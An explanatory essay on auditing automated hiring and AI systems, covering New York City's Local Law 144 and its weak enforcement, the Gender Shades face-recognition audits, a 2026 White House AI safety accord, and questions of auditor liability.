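Lawsuits depend on someone discovering the harm. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. One of them had reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and received an interview. This was in effect a one-person audit, and it worked because the rule was crude. An applicant whom the hiring tool moves from 95th place to 105th would learn nothing by applying twice, because the employer doesn't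 disclose the ranking.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on hiring tools, in force since July 2023, provides the best evidence of what a legal duty to audit achieves. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The law requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but doesn't require them for age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply.

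The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The supermarket's recruiters read only the top 100 applications, so they rule out the other 900 on the score alone, and the law should apply. It wouldn't apply to a rival supermarket that used the same tool but had its recruiters read every application and treat the score as one of several equal factors. Applicants couldn't tell the difference. As Consumer Reports explains in *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law places no duties on the vendor.

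Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. An employer with one violation a day could owe at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). Applicants can't sue under this law, but they can still sue under discrimination laws.

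### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers. The students searched employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had picked the 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results provide little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

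The researchers confirmed that 18 of the employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website may not use an automated tool, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because the law lets employers send it to candidates by email or post. The students never applied, so they couldn't have seen a notice sent that way. But an employer may also have posted no audit because it wrongly decided it was exempt, had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or was hiding a bad result. The public can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues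 call "null compliance".

It also prevents anyone from calculating a compliance rate. If only 20 of the 267 employers used a tool the law covers, 14 published audits would mean that 70 percent complied with the duty to publish. If all 267 did, the figure would be 5 percent. When the researchers had Consumer Reports email the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

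### Why employers might hide an audit

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. In a related study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.80. Wright and colleagues admit that they can't prove employers are hiding bad results, but this is the pattern one would expect if they were.

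An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit. If it estimates a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine, keeping the audit secret costs it about $5,500 a year on average. Publishing the audit gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more. When Wright and colleagues described this incentive, employers also faced the threat of federal enforcement. That threat has weakened since the government turned against disparate-impact cases in 2025, but applicants can still sue.

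Employers' published audits can also be misleading. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address.

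Many tools could turn out to break the four-fifths rule once applicants with missing data on sex or race are counted. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. If all 200 were women, the women's selection rate would be 265 in 700, and the ratio would drop to 0.76. This is the worst case, but readers can't tell from the published figure of 0.90 that it is possible. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on this subject, but the team has released its data and code for others to check.

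### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found the enforcement system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and only three reached the right place.

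The agency's own checks give little support for the idea that complaints were few because employers were behaving well. It had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. Those problems would need investigation to confirm, but a few borderline cases can't explain so wide a gap. The agency also hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Cunningham and Witt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that structured reviews often catch violations that individual complaints would never reveal.

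The agency accepted most of the recommendations, and in 2026 it gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine was emphasising enforcement of existing laws. The agency can therefore do more than it could during the Comptroller's review. But much of its recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, and a larger staff will help job applicants only if some of its members check hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools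 affect employees.

The law has changed some behaviour despite little enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, and one told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because the recruiters who took over may be more biased than the software, and nobody has to audit them.

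Wright and colleagues recommend covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and collecting the audits in one place. Both changes would make the law much easier to enforce. They also suggest an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio. This would give the audits more force, but the city would have to choose between conflicting ideas of fairness, which it has so far avoided.

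### Naming companies in public

Publicizing a bad finding doesn't require a regulator, and there is some evidence that it can work. In February 2018, a study called *Gender Shades* reported how often software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged whether a face was a man's or a woman's. All three did worst on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs of parliamentarians and added software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named.

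| Company | Named in February 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The two unnamed companies did about as badly in 2018 as the named ones had the year before, which suggests the field as a whole hadn't solved the problem in the meantime.

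However, the comparison is weaker than an experiment. It covered only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. Amazon and Kairos have no figures for 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies might have planned their updates anyway. They also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used, so part of the improvement could be specific to the test.

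*Saving Face* (2020) later found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task on which both had already been publicly audited. This is further evidence that companies respond to publicity, since Amazon too had updated its software after being named. But it also supports the worry that they fix only what an auditor has publicly tested. Fixing a task also doesn't make it worth doing, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's gender.

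Unlike the New York audits, *Gender Shades* compared well-known companies on one test and put the results in one place, so journalists could see at once which had done worst. A reporter who wanted to rank New York's employers would first have to find the audits, and the ones with the worst results may be missing.

### The White House accord

Publicity is also one of the few pressures behind the newest promise of outside audits in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later government statements list under SpaceX.

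*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, covering biological, chemical and cyber risks and whether models break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls too. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not cover the hiring tool's treatment of women.

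The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

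The auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could sign a contract on 30 December for a narrow audit that ends in 2028 and still meet the deadline. Six large companies are also looking for auditors at the same time, and there are few to choose from, so the companies are poorly placed to insist on independence. A board committee that hears directly from the auditor is useful, however, because directors can order changes that an outsider can only recommend.

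The accord imposes no penalty on signatories that don't comply. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. In October the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's earlier *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), but that warning doesn't give it the legal power to fine anyone. Other laws could apply in some cases. For example, a company that falsely told the public it had passed an audit might face a deception case, though one that openly missed the deadline probably wouldn't.

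The government could also make the promises compulsory. The accord mentions possible future laws, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said that day he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The same article reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donations are a good reason to prefer penalties written into law over ones that depend on the president's attitude, though they don't prove that officials would go easy on OpenAI. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", and that description seems about right, provided that further action follows.

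### When the auditor is at fault

Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool made up the result without running the 300 pairs of applications. The vendor could sue for breach of contract, but would have little reason to if it was happy with the result. The supermarket and the rejected applicants would find it harder to sue because they never signed that contract.

American accounting law has long dealt with this problem. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on those accounts, though they could be liable for fraud. The court feared that one mistake could otherwise expose an auditor to unlimited claims from strangers. Many US courts have since allowed claims from people whom the auditor knew would use the report. Under that approach, a supermarket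 named in the report as an intended reader would have a fair chance of winning a claim, while a rejected applicant would have a much smaller chance.

Certifiers of products face similar claims. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier acting as an EU notified body, approved the company's quality management. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must act if there is evidence that a product may not comply. French courts disagreed for years before holding TÜV liable for negligence to many of the women who had received the implants. The same problem could arise in audits of AI management, where an auditor can also approve good paperwork without testing the product.

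The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. It also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for notified bodies that breach certain duties. The hiring tool's auditor isn't a notified body, so these rules don't apply to it. California can remove an auditor from its register, which stops future audits but doesn't compensate anyone.

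Too much liability can make audits worse. An auditor who could lose everything over one missed fault will charge more, refuse risky clients, or fill the report with disclaimers until it is useless to readers. Even an honest auditor with a sound test can miss a rare fault. A sensible rule would therefore hold auditors liable for dishonest or careless work, or for hiding the limits of their work, but not for every fault found later.

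### Whether audits shield companies from blame

Critics of audits worry about the opposite case, in which an audit protects the company. After a scandal, the vendor can cite a clean report, the supermarket can say it relied on the vendor, and the auditor can cite the limits in the small print. The applicant is then worse off than if there had been no audit, because everyone seems to have taken care. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It says New York's law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

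The risk is greatest when the law rewards an audit. California's SB 813, in its original form, would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 sets a milder rule for hiring. Cunningham and Witt explain that using an automated tool will not be a defence against a discrimination claim, but that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This is a reasonable compromise, because a careful vendor would gain little from testing if courts ignored it, and a court that considers the testing can also consider any flaws in it.

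Audits can also hurt companies in court. If an auditor warned a vendor that its tool marked women down, and the vendor kept selling it unchanged, the report would help those women prove that the vendor knew. The New York evidence suggests that employers understand this, since some apparently broke the law rather than publish what their auditors had found. They would have had no reason to hide an audit if they believed it would protect them whatever its result.

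Employers that publish good audits and bury bad ones get legal credit for auditing without the legal risk of a bad finding. A law could prevent this by requiring employers to register each audit before it starts and publish the result, good or bad. Courts could also give credit only for what the auditor tested, and only if the auditor tested the version the employer used. An employer whose tool marked down an applicant for a career break could not then defend itself with an audit that found no bias based on names.
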